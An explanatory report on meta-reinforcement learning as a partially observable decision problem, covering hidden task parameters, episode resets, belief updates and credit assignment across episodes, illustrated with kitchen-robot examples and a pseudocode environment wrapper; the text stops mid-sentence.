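# Meta-reinforcement learning as a partially observable decision problem: hidden task parameters, episode resets and the meta-episode

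## Background: decision processes, episodes and learning across tasks

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that controls a robot or plays a game, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. It usually takes a great deal of practice to produce an agent for one problem. Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on a family of related problems, with the aim that it will quickly master a new problem from that family. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes the field as methods that "learn to reinforcement learn", and uses a robot cook as an example.

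A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen doesn't know where the pots and spices are. Training it from scratch there would take too long, and its first random movements could do damage. Practising in one other kitchen beforehand helps it with stoves and knives, but it will then look for pots where that kitchen had them. Practising in many kitchens is more useful because the robot can learn how to search a new one and go straight back to whatever it has found there.

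### Markov decision processes

The usual model of a single problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Time advances in steps. At each step the agent sees the current state of its environment and chooses an action; the environment then returns a reward and moves to a new state. An MDP is a tuple $M = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, R, P_0, \gamma, H)$, in which

- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions;
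- $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the dynamics, is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- $R(s, a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- $P_0(s)$ is the distribution of start states;
- $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor, which shrinks a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$;
- $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps before the interaction ends.

For the cook, the state might record where the robot stands, what it holds and which doors are open. One run from a start state to the end is an episode, and its return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

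$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t .$$

The agent acts according to a policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of taking each action in each state. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

Under the Markov assumption, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, so an optimal policy needs no memory. (With a finite horizon, the number of steps left also matters and has to be included in the state.) A reinforcement learning agent does not know $P$ or $R$ at the outset, so it needs many episodes of experience to learn the optimal policy for an MDP, but that policy can act on the current state alone.

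### Partial observability

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, drops the assumption that the agent sees the state. It adds a set of observations $\Omega$ and an observation function $O(o \mid s', a)$, the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ leads to state $s'$. The underlying state transitions are still Markov.

Suppose a pan is in either the left or the right cabinet, with equal probability, and the left door has frosted glass. When the robot looks through the glass, it sees a pan-like shape with probability 0.8 if the pan is there and 0.2 if it is not, independently on each look. After one look that shows no shape, the probability that the pan is on the left is 0.2. If an earlier look showed a shape, the two looks cancel and the probability is 0.5. The robot has good reason to open the right cabinet in the first case but no reason to prefer either cabinet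 in the second. A policy that uses only the latest observation cannot distinguish these cases, because that observation is "no shape" in both.

What the agent can use is its history,

$$h_t = (o_0, a_0, r_0, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, o_t),$$

and a history-dependent policy $\pi(a \mid h_t)$ chooses actions on the strength of all of it. Past rewards belong in the list. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference*, call their inclusion a subtle but important departure from what POMDP theory typically assumes. The reason is that in meta-reinforcement learning the reward function is itself among the unknowns. If one household likes its soup salty and another does not, the pot looks the same either way, and only the reward carries the difference.

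A history grows with every step. The belief condenses it into a probability for each possible state, $b_t(s) = \Pr(s_t = s \mid h_t)$. Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, give the update by Bayes' rule for the case where the agent sees its rewards. In the notation above it reads

$$b_{t+1}(s') = \eta \; O(o_{t+1} \mid s', a_t) \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a_t)\, \mathbf{1}[R(s, a_t) = r_t]\; b_t(s).$$

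The sum runs over the states the agent might have been in. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ removes any state that could not have produced the reward $r_t$, and the dynamics map the remaining probability to the next states. The factor $O$ then gives more weight to states that make the new observation likely, and the constant $\eta$ rescales the result to sum to one.

The belief is a sufficient statistic, so an agent can discard the history and act on $b_t$ without doing any worse. However, updating the belief requires correct models of $P$, $O$ and $R$, and Humplik and colleagues note that the exact belief is intractable in all but the simplest POMDPs. In practice, agents therefore use a neural network with memory or a learned approximation of the belief. *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still frames the choice this way.

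### Slow learning across tasks, fast learning inside one

Ordinary reinforcement learning takes much more experience than human learning. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) reported that the best Atari game-playing agents of the time trained on nearly 40 days of continuous play per game, while a human player needed two hours. They attributed this gap to the lack of a good prior. Without one, the agent has to rebuild its knowledge of the world from scratch each time.

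Meta-reinforcement learning supplies the prior through two nested processes. Outer learning is slow and runs across many tasks, each an MDP drawn from a task distribution $p(M)$. Training repeatedly draws a task, lets the agent act in it for a few episodes, and adjusts the agent's parameters $\theta$ to increase its average reward across tasks. Inner learning is fast and happens within a single task, as the agent adapts its behaviour to what it has experienced there. In a memory-based agent, $\theta$ stays frozen at test time, and all further improvement comes from inner learning.

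Duan and colleagues put both processes into a recurrent neural network, whose internal activations carry over from one step to the next. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) did the same in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, which appeared that same month. The network's weights change slowly, under a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Its activations change at every step and return to their initial values only when a new task begins. At each step the network receives its previous action and the reward that followed, along with whatever it observes. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward input, performance on their bandit problems (repeated choices between levers with unknown chances of giving a reward) fell to chance, because a bandit offers no other evidence about which lever is good.

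Memory in a recurrent network is one of several designs for meta-learning. In model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), outer learning finds good starting weights, and inner learning is gradient descent from those weights on data from the new task. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) fits both designs into one two-level scheme, but the division into levels is only implicit for agents that learn through memory. A trained recurrent agent has no separate learning routine; it is a policy that acts on a history, which is also what a POMDP calls for.

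Tasks in a family usually share their states and actions and differ in rewards, dynamics or start states. For example, a household's taste in soup affects the rewards, and an oven that runs hot affects the dynamics. Families vary in size. Alver and Precup work with families of two tasks, small enough to reason through by hand, while DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 2023) trained an agent in a simulated 3D world with over $10^{40}$ possible tasks. Test tasks are normally new draws from the family. Humplik and colleagues, for instance, train on 100 tasks and evaluate on another 1,000.

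Beck and colleagues point out that outer learning needs far more data than learning one task does, and that the procedure it produces fits the training family of tasks and may do badly on others. Outer learning therefore makes much more sense for a robot that will work in many new kitchens than for one that will stay in the same kitchen.

### Names and symbols

From here on, an *episode* is the interaction between one reset and the next, at most $H$ steps long. A *reset* returns the environment to a fresh start state of the same task and leaves the agent's memory alone. A *meta-episode* consists of all $N$ episodes on one task. Sometimes the first $K$ of these are *free exploration episodes*, whose rewards do not count; the cook's owner might allow an afternoon of rummaging before the first dinner. If $G_n$ is the return of episode $n$, outer learning tries to maximise

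$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, \sum_{n=K+1}^{N} G_n \right],$$

where the inner expectation is over what happens when the agent with parameters $\theta$ acts in task $M$. With $K = 0$ every episode counts from the first step.

The literature has no settled terms for a single episode or for a series of episodes on one task. *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL* (2023) uses "meta-episode" for experience that may span several episodes in one MDP. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses "outer task" for a series of "attempts". The most confusing term is "trial". Duan and colleagues use it for the whole series of episodes on one task, whereas the Adaptive Agents Team uses it for a single run between resets and calls the whole series an "episode". The team acknowledges this reversal in a footnote, explaining that its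 use of "trial" matches that in research on human behaviour. *AMAGO* (Grigsby, Fan and Zhu, 2023) also uses "trial" for the shorter unit.

| Work | Between two resets | Everything on one task | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage adopted here | episode | meta-episode | $H$ steps per episode, $N$ episodes, $K$ of them free |
| Duan and colleagues | episode | trial | $T$ steps, $n$ episodes |
| Wang and colleagues, 2016 | trial | episode | |
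| Alver and Precup | episode | trial | $K$ episodes in all |
| Beck and colleagues | episode | trial or lifetime | $T$ steps, $H$ episodes, $K$ of them free |
| Adaptive Agents Team | trial | episode | $k$ trials |
| Grigsby and colleagues | trial | rollout | $H$ steps in the whole rollout |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | attempt | outer task | $T_\xi$ steps in the whole outer task |

Papers define $H$ differently. In the survey by Beck and colleagues, it is the number of episodes. This report follows *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019), where $H$ is the number of steps in one episode and $H^+ = N \times H$ is the number of steps over which the agent's reward adds up. *Estimating Disentangled Belief about Hidden State and Hidden Task for Meta-RL* (2021) uses the same product, as does *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement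 Learning* (2025), which calls it the "meta-horizon".

The product is exact only when episodes have a fixed length. In the Adaptive Agents Team's world, episode length depends on the task and ranges from 75 to 300 steps. One of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues used in 2026 instead fixes the total at 500 steps. The agent must repeatedly find a hidden key and then a door, and it fits in more attempts if it remembers where they are.

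### The missing label

Each kitchen on its own is an MDP, and the best policy for it needs no memory. If the robot does not know which kitchen it is in, a policy without memory may no longer be the best one.

A stripped-down case makes this exact. In half of all kitchens the pan is in the left cabinet, and in the other half it is in the right one. The doors are now opaque. An episode lasts one step: the robot opens one door and earns 1 if the pan is there and 0 if not, after which somebody shuts the door again. The robot gets ten episodes in the same kitchen. (Alver and Precup use a two-lever bandit of exactly this form.) A robot trained only in left-hand kitchens always opens the left door, which earns 10 in those kitchens and 0 in the rest. More generally, take any policy without memory and let $q$ be the probability that it opens the left door. Its expected reward per episode is

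$$\tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - q) = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

or 5 over the meta-episode, whatever $q$ is. No amount of training can improve on that. A policy with memory can open either door first, then stay with it if the pan was there and switch if it was not, for an expected total of $\tfrac{1}{2} + 9 = 9.5$. A policy that is told where the pan is gets 10.

The Markov assumption fails here if we treat what the robot sees as the state. At the start of the first episode, choosing the left door gives a reward with probability one half. At the start of the second, the robot stands on the same spot in front of the same closed doors, but the probability is now 1 or 0, depending on what happened in the first. An MDP requires the current state and action to determine this probability, so what the robot sees is not a state in that sense.

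According to Alver and Precup, the identity of the current task is part of the environment's state, but the agent receives no direct information about it. If the agent were told the task, the task and the visible state would together form a proper state again. The problem would then be multi-task reinforcement learning, which Beck and colleagues regard as an easier version of meta-reinforcement learning. The task must also stay fixed across episodes for the agent to benefit from remembering them. If a new kitchen replaced the old one after every episode, the robot would gain nothing by remembering where the last pan was. Grigsby and colleagues class that case as zero-shot generalization, and reserve meta-reinforcement learning for tasks that stay fixed over several episodes. They call the problem with a fixed but unlabelled task an "implicit POMDP", since the kitchen's identity is a part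 of the state that the robot cannot see.

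## From a distribution of tasks to one POMDP

We can write the robot's problem as an explicit POMDP by including the kitchen in the state and specifying which parts of the state the robot observes.

### The state

Humplik and colleagues do this for a single episode. Their state is a pair $(M, s)$, the task together with the state inside the task. The environment draws $M$ from $p(M)$ at the start and never changes it. If a subscript says which task a function belongs to, the start distribution is $p(M)\,P_{0,M}(s)$, the reward is $R_M(s,a)$, and the dynamics are

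$$\Pr(M', s' \mid M, s, a) = \mathbf{1}[M' = M]\; P_M(s' \mid s, a).$$

To cover several episodes, they suggest changing the tasks so that each resets after a fixed number of steps. Beck and colleagues use the same pair and send the agent from a task's terminal states back to its start states.

Strictly speaking, the pair is too small. If a reset comes every $H$ steps, we cannot say whether the next transition is a reset without knowing how many steps have passed, and neither $M$ nor $s$ contains that number. Nor can we say whether the robot will wake up in the same kitchen or a new one without knowing how many episodes have passed. The full state is therefore

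$$x_t = (M,\; s_t,\; n_t,\; j_t),$$

where $n_t$, from 1 to $N$, is the number of the current episode and $j_t$, from 0 to $H-1$, is the step within it.

Only $M$ has to be hidden. The agent sees $s_t$, and if $N$ and $H$ never vary, an agent with memory can work out the rest of the state by counting. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the Adaptive Agents Team drew $N$ at random between 1 and 6 in training, so an agent that only counted would know how many episodes had passed but not how many were left. The team's agent therefore receives the number of episodes remaining, the time left in the current one and the time until the last one begins. Without these inputs, $N$ would be a second hidden variable, which would matter because exploration is worth more when many episodes remain.

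Sometimes nothing about the task is hidden. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained language models to make several attempts at the same task. One of their four environments was Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with the whole board in view. The board already identifies the task, so an ideal agent would not need to remember earlier attempts. If a language model benefits from remembering them anyway, the POMDP does not explain why. A likelier reason is that the model cannot plan the whole solution at first sight and works out part of it during the failed attempt.

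### The transition rule

Suppose for the moment that every episode lasts exactly $H$ steps. After action $a$ in state $(M, s, n, j)$ the agent earns $R_M(s,a)$, and the next state is

$$
\begin{cases}
(M,\; s',\; n,\; j+1), \quad s' \sim P_M(\cdot \mid s, a) & \text{if } j < H-1, \\
(M,\; s',\; n+1,\; 0), \quad s' \sim P_{0,M} & \text{if } j = H-1 \text{ and } n < N, \\
(M',\; s',\; 1,\; 0), \quad M' \sim p(M),\; s' \sim P_{0,M'} & \text{if } j = H-1 \text{ and } n = N.
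\end{cases}
$$

The top line covers steps within an episode, where the task's own dynamics apply. The middle line is a reset. In a POMDP, this is an ordinary transition whose outcome does not depend on the action. If a task can end early, the middle or bottom line applies as soon as the agent reaches a terminal state.

The bottom line ends the meta-episode and draws a new task. That draw is independent of everything the agent has done, so no earlier action can affect the rewards that follow, and the process can end there. Beck and colleagues end it there, which makes each meta-episode one episode of the POMDP. The agent's memory returns to its initial value at the same moment, as in the 2016 agent of Wang and colleagues. Human memory can't be reset this way, so when the Adaptive Agents Team collected scores from 100 human players for comparison, it let each player attempt a given task with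 only one value of $N$.

At a reset, the agent loses its position, any objects it was holding and every change it has made to its surroundings. The task and the agent's memory carry over. Undoing the changes can help the agent. In one task that the Adaptive Agents Team designed by hand, the agent must hold a black cube that does not exist at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube from other objects, and another destroys the objects needed to make it. After a wrong guess, the agent can no longer make the cube in that episode, but the reset restores the objects, and the agent still knows which combination to avoid.

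Alver and Precup arrive at nearly the same process by a different device. Textbooks often model the end of an episode as an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and in which it earns nothing. Alver and Precup alter each task so that the first $K-1$ attempts to enter the absorbing state lead to a start state instead, and the $K$th attempt goes through. (Their $K$ is the $N$ used here.)

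They try this in a corridor where the robot starts between two ends, one of which is the goal, and has two episodes. Suppose each end is two cells from the start and the goal is on the right. A robot that tries the left end first takes two steps to find nothing there and four more to reach the goal, where it earns 10. The original task would end at this point, but the altered task returns the robot to the start. Two steps later it earns another 10 and enters the absorbing state. The alteration lets the standard MDP objective, a single discounted sum over all time, cover the whole meta-episode without mentioning episodes. Alver and Precup write the state as the observation plus the task's identity, but "$K-1$ times" makes sense only if the environment counts episodes, so the episode number is implicitly part of the state.

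Jiang and colleagues instead end the meta-episode at the agent's first success, or after three attempts if it never succeeds. The agent never gets to repeat a success more quickly, so information is useful to it only until it first succeeds.

### What the agent observes

Beck and colleagues define the observation as the current state of the task together with the previous action and reward:

$$o_t = (s_t,\; a_{t-1},\; r_{t-1}).$$

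We can see why both additions are necessary from the two cabinets. Suppose the robot opens the left door with probability $q$ and afterwards knows that it earned 1 but not which door it opened. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the pan is on the left is

$$\frac{\tfrac12 q}{\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12 (1-q)} = q.$$

With $q = \tfrac12$, the agent learns nothing from the reward alone or the door alone, but the two together identify the task. Unknown dynamics raise the same problem, since a move to a new state is evidence about $P_M$ only if the agent knows which action preceded it.

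The agent receives its own previous action as an input because a neural network typically outputs probabilities, and a separate random draw picks the action. Without this input, the network has no record of which action was picked.

A reward of zero can also be evidence about the task. In Alver and Precup's corridor, a robot that reaches the left end and receives no reward learns that the goal is on the right. A zero is uninformative only if every task that is still possible would also have given zero. Alver and Precup say recurrent agents perform poorly under sparse rewards because an agent cannot update its belief about the task without an immediate reward. This is too strong as a general claim, but most zeros in a large maze are uninformative, so the explanation may still be right for the cases they have in mind.

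The first step of a meta-episode has no previous action or reward, so Duan and colleagues use zeros as placeholders. The placeholder for the action is the code for action 0, which is a real action. The two can still be distinguished because the network's memory is in its initial state only at the start of a meta-episode.

### How the agent learns of a reset

The observation above does not mark resets, so the agent has to infer that one has happened when it finds itself at a start state. This is often easy. In the corridor, the reward of 10 arrives just as the episode ends, and the robot is suddenly back where it began. It is harder when the dynamics are also unknown. Suppose some kitchens have a wet floor on which the robot sometimes slides back to its starting point. An unmarked reset then looks just like a slide, and the robot will overestimate the chance that the floor is wet. Ideal inference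 would allow for both explanations, but a trained network has to learn to do so.

Duan and colleagues avoid the ambiguity with a termination flag. The network receives $(s, a, r, d)$ at each step, where $d = 1$ if the episode has just ended and $d = 0$ otherwise, and it keeps its memory across episodes. They also tried clearing part of the memory at each reset, reasoning that some of what an agent remembers concerns only the current episode, but found no improvement. *Recurrent Reinforcement Learning with Memoroids* (2024) instead uses a "begin flag" that equals 1 at the first observation of an episode. The two flags are nearly the same when a wrapper resets the environment automatically, because $d = 1$ then arrives with the new start state. They differ at the first step of a meta-episode, when the begin flag is 1 and Duan and colleagues' placeholder for $d$ is 0.

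A reset can also take up a step of its own. In the 2026 work of Wang and colleagues on agents with a fixed amount of memory, the agent sees the final state of an attempt and chooses an action as usual. The environment ignores the action, gives no reward and returns the first observation of the next attempt. The step counts towards the length of the task, so with 500 steps in total, an agent that needs 19 steps per attempt completes 25 attempts rather than 26. This design lets the agent see how each attempt ended, whereas under the transition rule above, the start state replaces the final state and the agent loses one piece of evidence about the dynamics per episode. A small drawback is that the agent's input after the reset includes the ignored action, which it has to learn to disregard.

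Jiang and colleagues have their language model write a reflection after each failed attempt, covering what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt, and add the text to its memory. In POMDP terms, the reflection is an action that changes the agent's memory but not the environment. They train the reflection on the reward from the following episode, so it could not improve if credit assignment stopped at the reset.

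### Credit across resets

Credit does stop at the reset in an implementation with one easily made mistake. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train the policy with the help of a value estimate $V(h_t)$, a prediction of the return still to come given the history so far. They adjust the estimate towards a target,

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma\,(1 - \text{done}_t)\, V(h_{t+1}),$$

in which the factor $(1 - \text{done}_t)$ removes the prediction when the episode is over. In an ordinary MDP this is right because, as *Recurrent Reinforcement Learning with Memoroids* puts it in defining the flag, the discounted return after a terminal state is always zero. It is wrong at a reset within a meta-episode, where up to $N-1$ further episodes are still to come. If the programmer passes the inner flag $d_t$ to the learning algorithm as $\text{done}_t$, the target for the last step of each episode is just $r_t$,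 and nothing earned later can count in favour of anything done earlier.

Adding a battered saucepan to the two-cabinet kitchen shows how cutting off the value estimate at each reset can reduce total reward. The saucepan always earns 0.8, and using it reveals nothing about where the good pan is. Over ten one-step episodes, opening a door first still earns 9.5 on average, including 0.5 in the first episode, while using the saucepan every time earns 8. If the value estimate is cut off at each reset, the robot compares only 0.5 with 0.8 and uses the saucepan ten times.

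The agent's memory works in this example. If it ever opened a door, it would remember the result and choose the good pan from then on. Random exploration will sometimes make it open doors during training, but training does not credit that action with the gains in later episodes. An agent with this error can use information it comes across, but has no incentive to give up reward in the current episode to look for it.

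The Adaptive Agents Team states the correct rule in its appendix, which is to keep the agent's memory at inner resets and apply the same non-zero discount factor there as everywhere else. The simplest way to follow this rule is to use separate flags for the end of an episode and the end of the meta-episode. In the wrapper below, the episode flag `d` goes to the agent as an input, and the meta-episode flag `e` goes to the learning algorithm.

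```
start():
    M ← draw a task from p(M)            # never shown to the agent
    s ← draw a start state from P0 of M
    n ← 1;  j ← 0
    return observation (s, action 0, reward 0, d = 0, n, j)

step(a):
    r ← R_M(s, a)
    s ← draw the next state from P_M(· | s, a)
    j ← j + 1
    d ← 1 if s is terminal or j = H, else 0      # episode over
    e ← 1 if d = 1 and n = N, else 0             # meta-episode over
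    c ← r if n > K, else 0                       # reward that counts
    if d = 1 and e = 0:
        s ← draw a start state from P0 of M      # same task
        n ← n + 1;  j ← 0
    return observation (s, a, r, d, n, j), reward c, done e

training loop:
    clear the agent's memory only when e = 1
    value target: c + γ (1 − e) V(next history)
```

Some recent training methods for language models do not use a value estimate. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, generate a group of meta-episodes on the same task, each three episodes long, and count the successes in each. Every action in a meta-episode gets the same credit, equal to that meta-episode's successes minus the group's average. If four meta-episodes contain 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes, their actions get $-1.5$, $-0.5$, $0.5$ and $1.5$. Early exploration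 therefore gets credit for later successes, but so do pointless steps, and an action in the third episode gets credit for a success in the first, which it cannot have caused. The method needs enough samples for these errors in credit to average out.

Jiang and colleagues make the amount of credit that crosses a reset adjustable. For an action at step $j$ of episode $n$, they use the return

$$G_{n,j} = g_{n,j} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_{m,0}, \qquad g_{n,j} = \sum_{l=j}^{H-1} \gamma_{\text{step}}^{\,l-j}\, r_{n,l},$$

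with one discount factor for steps within an episode and another for whole episodes. Setting $\gamma_{\text{traj}} = 0$ reproduces the cut exactly. In the saucepan kitchen, opening a door gives up 0.3 now and gains 0.2 in each of nine later episodes, so it pays only if $\gamma_{\text{traj}} + \gamma_{\text{traj}}^2 + \dots + \gamma_{\text{traj}}^9$ exceeds 1.5. That requires a $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ slightly above 0.6. Jiang and colleagues use 0.6 by default. It worked best in Sokoban and in a simulated web shop, whereas Minesweeper, where the agent has to find hidden mines, did better with 0.9.

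There is a catch in using two discount factors. If $\gamma_{\text{step}} = 1$, the formula is an ordinary return with a discount that applies only at resets:

$$G_{n,j} = r_{n,j} + G_{n,j+1} \;\text{ within an episode}, \qquad G_{n,H-1} = r_{n,H-1} + \gamma_{\text{traj}}\, G_{n+1,0} \;\text{ at a reset}.$$

If $\gamma_{\text{step}} < 1$, this no longer works. Each step discounts the remaining rewards of the current episode but not those of later episodes, so $G_{n,j}$ is not $r_{n,j} + \gamma_{\text{step}}\, G_{n,j+1}$. One can still compute the return from a finished meta-episode, but an algorithm that relies on a value estimate would have to estimate the current episode's rewards and the later episodes' rewards separately.

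### Which rewards count

The wrapper gives the agent the reward $r$ in every episode but passes a reward to the learning algorithm only after the first $K$ episodes. The general objective, written as one sum over the whole meta-episode, is

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{NH-1} \gamma^t \, w(n_t)\, r_t \right], \qquad w(n) = \mathbf{1}[n > K].$$

The agent still has to observe the rewards that do not count, because they are evidence about the task. Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, implement this in a variant of Duan and colleagues' recurrent agent. The network receives the rewards of all episodes as inputs, but rewards from the exploration episodes are set to zero in the returns used to update its weights.

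With $K = 0$ we get the total-reward objective of Duan and colleagues. They point out that maximising it is the same as minimising regret, the shortfall from the best possible total. Lin and colleagues define regret for one task as

$$\text{Reg}_N(M) = N J^*(M) - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=1}^N G_n\right],$$

where $J^*(M)$ is the return per episode of an oracle, a policy that is told the task. Averaged over the task distribution, the first term is a constant that no agent can influence, so the policy with the highest total also has the lowest regret. In the saucepan kitchen the oracle earns 10, and opening a door first leaves a regret of 0.5.

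With $K = N-1$, only the last episode counts. The simplest version of MAML has this form, with one episode of data for the gradient step and one to evaluate the result. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020) also trains with one exploration episode and one exploitation episode, but uses a separate policy for each. At test time the exploitation policy can act for any number of episodes, but nothing it discovers in one carries over to the next.

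The choice of $K$ can change which behaviour is best. If the robot has only two episodes in the saucepan kitchen and both count, using the saucepan twice earns 1.6 and opening a door first earns 1.5, so the robot should not open a door. If only the second episode counts, opening a door first earns 1, while never opening one earns at most 0.8. Beck and colleagues write that a free exploration period allows the agent to take more risks. Not counting the first episode is the right objective only if the risks taken in it do no real harm at test time, such as breaking crockery.

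*MAGE* (2026), another method for language models, rewards improvement. The reward for episode $n$ is its return minus that of the episode before, $G_n - G_{n-1}$, with $G_0 = 0$. This looks like a new objective, but without discounting the sum telescopes:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} (G_n - G_{n-1}) = G_N.$$

So rewarding improvement amounts to rewarding the last episode alone. With a discount factor $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ below 1 across episodes, each earlier episode gets back a fraction $1 - \gamma_{\text{traj}}$ of the weight it would have in a plain discounted sum. (This assumes that each later episode enters the return once, as in Jiang and colleagues' formula. The printed formula in *MAGE* adds up full returns that already include later episodes, and taken literally it counts some of them several times.)

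| Work | Episodes in training | Weight on episode $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | 2 to 500 | 1, with a discount that runs on through resets |
| MAML, simplest version | 2 | 0, then 1 |
| *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* | 2 | 0, then 1 |
| Stadie and colleagues | any $N$ | 0 for the first $K$, then 1 |
| Jiang and colleagues | up to 3, ending at the first success | $\gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,n-1}$ |
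| *MAGE*, undiscounted | any $N$ | 0 until the last, then 1 |
| Lin and colleagues | 3 | 1, counting successes |

Discounting can partly undo the intended effect of the weights. The objective in Beck and colleagues' survey restarts the discount in every episode, so equal weights count all episodes equally. Duan and colleagues let the discount run on across episodes, with $\gamma = 0.99$. Their mazes allow up to 250 steps per episode, and $0.99^{250}$ is about 0.08. If an agent uses up its whole first episode, a reward in the second therefore counts for less than a tenth of what it would have at the same step of the first. This also encourages the agent to find the target quickly in the first episode, which is partly what Duan and colleagues want. But over many long episodes, a running discount gradually comes to have the same effect as the cut at resets, even when the code is correct.

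### Where the reduction comes from

The idea of treating an unknown process as a known process with a hidden part is much older than meta-reinforcement learning. Duan and colleagues trace it to dual control theory, which the Soviet engineer A. A. Feldbaum set out in 1960. The control is "dual" because the controller's actions both steer the system and affect how good its estimate of the system will be. Feldbaum noted that dynamic programming, which works backwards from the final step, can solve the problem in principle but is usually impractical.

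Zintgraf and colleagues trace a parallel line of work in Bayesian decision theory, from Richard Bellman in 1956 through J. J. Martin in 1967 to Michael Duff and Andrew Barto in 2002. This work adds the agent's belief about the unknown dynamics and rewards to the state, which gives the Bayes-adaptive MDP. Duan and colleagues also mention research from 2010 on "mixed observability" MDPs, in which the agent sees only some components of the state. The POMDP built above is one of these, with the further restriction that its hidden component never changes during a meta-episode.

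Bayesian methods need an explicit prior over tasks and must update it by calculation. Duan and colleagues' own contribution was to avoid both requirements by training a recurrent network on the wrapper's output. This needs only sampled tasks, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can do the training. They acknowledged that a general-purpose algorithm ignores the episodic structure of the problem. It has to learn from experience that the task stays the same after a reset.

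## What an optimal agent does, and how the horizon changes it

An ideal agent would know the whole construction in advance, including the task distribution and the fact that the task stays the same after a reset. It would not know which task it is currently in. We can work out exactly what such an agent would do in a small example.

Each episode is one dinner. The robot can cook on the hob, which earns a reward of 0.5 in every kitchen, or in the oven. In 30% of kitchens the oven is good and earns 1. In the rest it burns the dinner and earns 0. The robot knows these figures, but good and bad ovens look the same. It will cook $N$ dinners in the same kitchen.

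### The belief update

Let $b_t(M)$ be the probability of task $M$ given the history $h_t$. The agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and sees the next state $s'$. By Bayes' rule,

$$b_{t+1}(M) = \frac{\Pr(a, r, s' \mid M, h_t)\; b_t(M)}{\sum_{M'} \Pr(a, r, s' \mid M', h_t)\; b_t(M')}.$$

The probability of what just happened has three factors: the agent chose $a$, the task paid $r$, and the task moved to $s'$. Writing $\rho_M(r \mid s,a)$ for the probability of the reward (1 or 0 if rewards are not random), we have

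$$\Pr(a, r, s' \mid M, h_t) = \pi(a \mid h_t)\; \rho_M(r \mid s, a)\; P_M(s' \mid s, a).$$

The first factor does not contain $M$, because the agent chooses on the strength of its history and has no other access to the task. It is therefore the same in every term of the fraction and cancels, as Humplik and colleagues show in an appendix:

$$b_{t+1}(M) = \frac{\rho_M(r \mid s, a)\, P_M(s' \mid s, a)\; b_t(M)}{\sum_{M'} \rho_{M'}(r \mid s, a)\, P_{M'}(s' \mid s, a)\; b_t(M')}.$$

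This is simpler than the general POMDP update, which sums over all the states the agent might have been in. Here the agent sees $s$, and the hidden part of the state never changes.

In the kitchen, one dinner from the oven shows whether the oven is good. The belief that it is good goes from 0.3 to 1 if the dinner succeeds and to 0 if it burns. A dinner from the hob earns 0.5 whether or not the oven is good, so the belief stays at 0.3. If good ovens also burned one dinner in five, a burnt dinner would lower the belief to $0.06/(0.06 + 0.7)$, or about 0.08, instead of 0.

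The probability of choosing an action cancels here because the history records which action the agent took. In the earlier case of the two cabinets, the probability $q$ of opening the left door stayed in the posterior because the robot did not know which door it had opened and had to average over its own choices. Even when the probability cancels, the action still determines what evidence the agent receives, so a robot that always uses the hob learns nothing about the oven.

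An agent can therefore compute its belief from experience that a different policy collected. Humplik and colleagues rely on this to train a belief network on stored data from older versions of their agent. It works only if the other policy also lacked access to the task. Suppose the robot sees the owner, who knows the oven, choose it for dinner, but does not see how the dinner turns out. The owner's choice depends on $M$, so its probability does not cancel in the belief update, and the robot should conclude that the oven is good.

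### What a reset adds

At the last step of an episode the task still pays a reward, but the next state comes from the start distribution. The update therefore has $P_{0,M}(s')$ where it would otherwise have $P_M(s' \mid s,a)$. Multiplying all the factors since the beginning of the meta-episode gives

$$b(M) \;\propto\; p(M) \prod_{\text{episodes}} P_{0,M}(\text{start state}) \prod_{\text{other steps}} P_M(s' \mid s, a) \prod_{\text{all steps}} \rho_M(r \mid s, a).$$

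Humplik and colleagues have only one start-state factor in their version, because they fold later resets into the dynamics.

If all tasks share one start distribution, the factor $P_{0,M}$ cancels just as the policy did. The reset changes the agent's position and leaves its belief about the task alone. If start states differ between tasks, each reset is a fresh piece of evidence. Suppose the oven has a clock, which is lit at the start of a dinner with probability 0.8 if the oven is good and 0.4 if it is bad, independently each time. A lit clock raises the belief from 0.3 to

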